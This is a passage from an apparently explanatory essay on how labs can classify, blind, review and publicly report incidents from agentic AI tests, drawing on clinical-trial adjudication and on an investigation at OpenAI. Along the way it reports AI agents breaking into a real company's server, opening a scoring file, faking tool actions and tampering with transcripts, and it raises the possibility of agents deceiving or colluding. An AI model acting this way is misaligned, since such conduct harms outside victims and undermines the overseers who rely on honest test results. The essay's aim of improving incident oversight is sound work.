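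$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.52.$$

Raw agreement can be misleading when incidents are rare. If two readers classify 100 events, and both call two of them incidents, only one reader calls another 10 incidents (five each), and both call the other 88 artifacts, they agree 90% of the time. Kappa is only 0.23, because they agreed on just two of the 12 events that at least one of them called an incident.

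### When committees make little difference

Committees are expensive and often change the results little. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016) combined 47 trials with 275,078 patients. On average, the committees and the local assessors produced the same estimates of how well treatments worked, with a ratio of 1.00 between them (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04).

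Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, reached a similar conclusion. In individual trials, committees and local doctors agreed about 90% of the time on whether a patient had had a stroke. Adjudication cost up to about £136,000 per trial and averaged £2,295 for each outcome it corrected.

Agreement was much worse on causes. In one stroke trial, the two sides graded how likely the treatment was to have caused each serious adverse event. They agreed on 54% of events, and kappa was only 0.31 even with partial credit for similar grades. A lab's readers will probably have similar trouble deciding whether a prompt explains an agent's behavior.

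The reassuring averages also come from comparisons between two groups of patients. If local doctors overcount strokes equally in both, the comparison hardly changes. An agentic test usually has no second group, so the same overcounting would distort its result.

The test team also knows which model it tested, like a doctor who knows which patients got the new drug. Evidence on such trials is more limited. In two of them, committees had looked for events independently, and the local figures seemed to favor the new treatment (a ratio of 0.76), but the interval, 0.48 to 1.12, is consistent with no difference. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found a slight discrepancy on one outcome and none on another. In simulations, Godolphin and colleagues found that biased misclassification of roughly 2% to 6% of patients could change a trial's result, though they knew of no stroke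 trial where this had happened.

Events that a committee rejects can still be important. In the heart-failure trials, committees confirmed 88% to 99% of the reported cardiovascular deaths but only 62% to 88% of the hospital admissions for heart failure. Wandel and colleagues found that patients whose admissions the committee rejected later died at about the same rate as those whose admissions it confirmed. Strict definitions can exclude a real event because paperwork is missing. A lab should therefore keep every event in its report, including those that readers class as artifacts.

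### Hiding the ending from the readers

For an agentic test, someone other than the readers can prepare each file. This person removes the names of the lab and the model, the planned release date and the test team's opinion, and ends the transcript just after the event so that the readers can't see whether anyone suffered harm. The readers grade the agent's conduct and its likely cause, and lock those grades. Then they get the rest of the file and apply any criteria that depend on the result. If a grade changes later, the lab can see that the change came after the readers learned the outcome.

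A lab could also measure its own outcome bias by copying Caplan and colleagues' design. It would write two versions of a file, one in which a login succeeds and one in which it fails, and give each reader one at random. This needs more than two readers, so the lab might do it once a year with a larger panel.

The same method can make judgments about staff fairer. Investigators could mix the alert that preceded a break-in with 20 alerts that turned out to be harmless, and ask experienced responders which ones they would have stopped a test for. If few choose the alert that preceded the break-in, the decision to continue the test was probably reasonable given what staff knew, even if the stopping rule needs to change.

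Blinding has limits. *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol* acknowledges that its committee was officially blinded but could work out a patient's group from the medical records in most cases. A model's writing style or the format of the harness could similarly reveal the lab. Employees will often recognise their own company's test, and anyone who has read about a break-in in the news can't be blinded to it.

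Removing too much can also destroy evidence. Replacing a real victim's name with an invented one prevents readers from judging whether the agent should have recognised that the company was real. The file should keep the victim's details, and readers should be required to treat them as confidential. It should also keep the agent's reasoning, but readers should grade the agent's actions before reading it, because an agent's excuses can influence people as well as automated monitors.

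### AI models as readers

Two people can't read 2,000 long transcripts, so AI models will have to do much of the first reading. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in free computing credits on AI analysis in six days. The models produced well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check. One model reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for faked tool actions found 96 transcripts but missed others, including the transcript of the agent that started the main message board.

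The results can also depend heavily on what the AI readers are asked to look for. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches used looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring, and put the figure at around 50%. A lab should therefore register the exact instructions it will give its AI readers.

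Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies from their AI readers but could not rule out deception. A lab can reduce this risk by using a model from another developer. Running three copies of one model is less useful, because they would probably miss most of the same things.

People still need to check a sample. Suppose the AI readers flag 100 of the 2,000 transcripts. People read all of those and a random 100 of the other 1,900, and find nothing in the random sample. At 95% confidence, up to about 55 unread transcripts could still contain a missed event. If the random sample is 300 transcripts and people again find nothing, the number falls to about 17. These figures assume that people notice every event in what they read, which is optimistic when a transcript runs to millions of tokens.

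The records also need checking. Wijk and colleagues traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts of the agents that sent them, and estimated that their dataset included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. A lab could do the same with entries from its network log. Despite all the errors, Wijk and colleagues judged that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

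### Who should decide

| Who classifies the event | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test team | Knows the environment and can answer within hours | Would be judging its own mistakes |
| Separate group inside the lab | Can see confidential data without new agreements | Works for a company that wants to release the model |
| Outside evaluator | Has less at stake in the product and can publish a disagreement | Needs the lab's cooperation, and may want to be invited back |
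| Public investigator | Could have a legal right to records and interviews | Would be slower, and would have to learn each lab's systems |

These roles can be combined. The test team can establish the facts, and two readers, one from a separate internal group and one from outside, can classify the event. A public investigator would be worth the delay only for the worst cases, such as a break-in with many victims.

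The usual model for a public investigator is an air-accident body such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the airlines and the aviation regulator. Such bodies look for causes and recommend changes, and leave legal liability to others. Ezell and colleagues describe a classification used in aviation that sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, unsafe supervision, and the organisation's influence. For an agent's break-in, these could be the login itself, an open network port, the lack of live monitoring, and a launch date that left no time to check the port. An investigator who works through all four levels is less likely to treat the open port as the only cause.

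A break-in is easier to hide than a plane crash because the lab may be the only one that knows about it. A public investigator would therefore depend on mandatory reporting and preserved logs. The investigator should also be separate from whoever imposes fines. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, but it also enforces the law, which gives a lab's lawyers a reason to volunteer as little as possible.

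### METR's proposal

METR's proposal of July 28, 2026 relies on independent researchers instead of a new public body. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with outsiders leading or at least closely reviewing the investigations. The investigators would ask what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work.

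METR asks for a lot of access:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior;
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident;
- interviews with staff;
- permission to search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training.

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes.

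The investigation at OpenAI, which began the day after METR published its proposal, met only some of these requests. Wijk and colleagues got transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevents the kind of re-runs that led Anthropic to change its verdict on its own incidents. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behavior arose in training, which is central to METR's second set of questions.

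Labs understandably worry that their training data and methods, which are among their most valuable secrets, could leak from an outside organisation. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Investigators can reduce the risk by working on the lab's premises, as they did at OpenAI. The lab can also redact the published report. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others.

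Cost is a weaker objection to a short investigation than to a full one. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate incidents. But a full investigation could take months, and an ablation test may require retraining a large model, which probably only the lab can afford. METR suggests a narrower first investigation, which would give the public basic facts early and let the lab reserve the expensive work for incidents that remain unexplained.

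Investigators who depend on an invitation also have a reason to be lenient. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A lab could reduce this pressure by naming its investigator and agreeing on the terms of access before a test, when neither side knows whether the investigator will find anything embarrassing.

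### What the final report contains

On the registered reporting date, the lab publishes an entry for every event that met a trigger or that readers classified. For the example test, part of the report might look like this:

| Event | Rule applied | Class | Test fault as an explanation | Disagreement or departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3: an agent logged in to a real company's server | Triggers 1 and 2 | Serious incident | Unclear prompt: possible | Inside reader chose "probable"; outside and third readers chose "possible" |
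| Day 6: an agent opened a scoring file left on its machine | No trigger | Test artifact | Misplaced file: probable, after 50 re-runs | None |
| Day 8: an agent overloaded the software server, and an engineer had to step in | Trigger 8, judged afterwards | Serious incident | Low server capacity: possible | Outside reader did not consider it serious |
| Day 9: the firewall blocked six attempts to reach the internet, all with one cause | Grouping rule for near misses | Serious incident | Faulty update program: certain | Staff stopped the test two hours late |

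The entry for day 8 is labelled "judged afterwards" because no specific trigger covered the event, so the decider used the catch-all clause. The decider's written reasons should accompany the entry. If the lab adds a new category after the test, events in that category need the same label.

The report should also list the triggers that no event met, with the number of runs and the result of the check on the monitors. Otherwise "no tampering with logs" could mean the lab never looked for any. Departures from the plan need their own list, since some, such as a change of reader or a broken log, don't concern any particular event. If re-runs are still under way on the reporting date, the lab can publish the grade as "conditional" and give a date for the update.

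Wijk and colleagues' report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions without disclosing it in the text. The lab can use a similar statement for its own redactions. The outside reader should write it, because the lab has an interest in calling its own deletions minor.

The report should include the grades each reader gave before any discussion, and kappa if there are enough events to calculate it. Without the original grades, a classification that the readers reached only after a long argument would look unanimous. A reader who still disagrees should be able to explain why in their own words.
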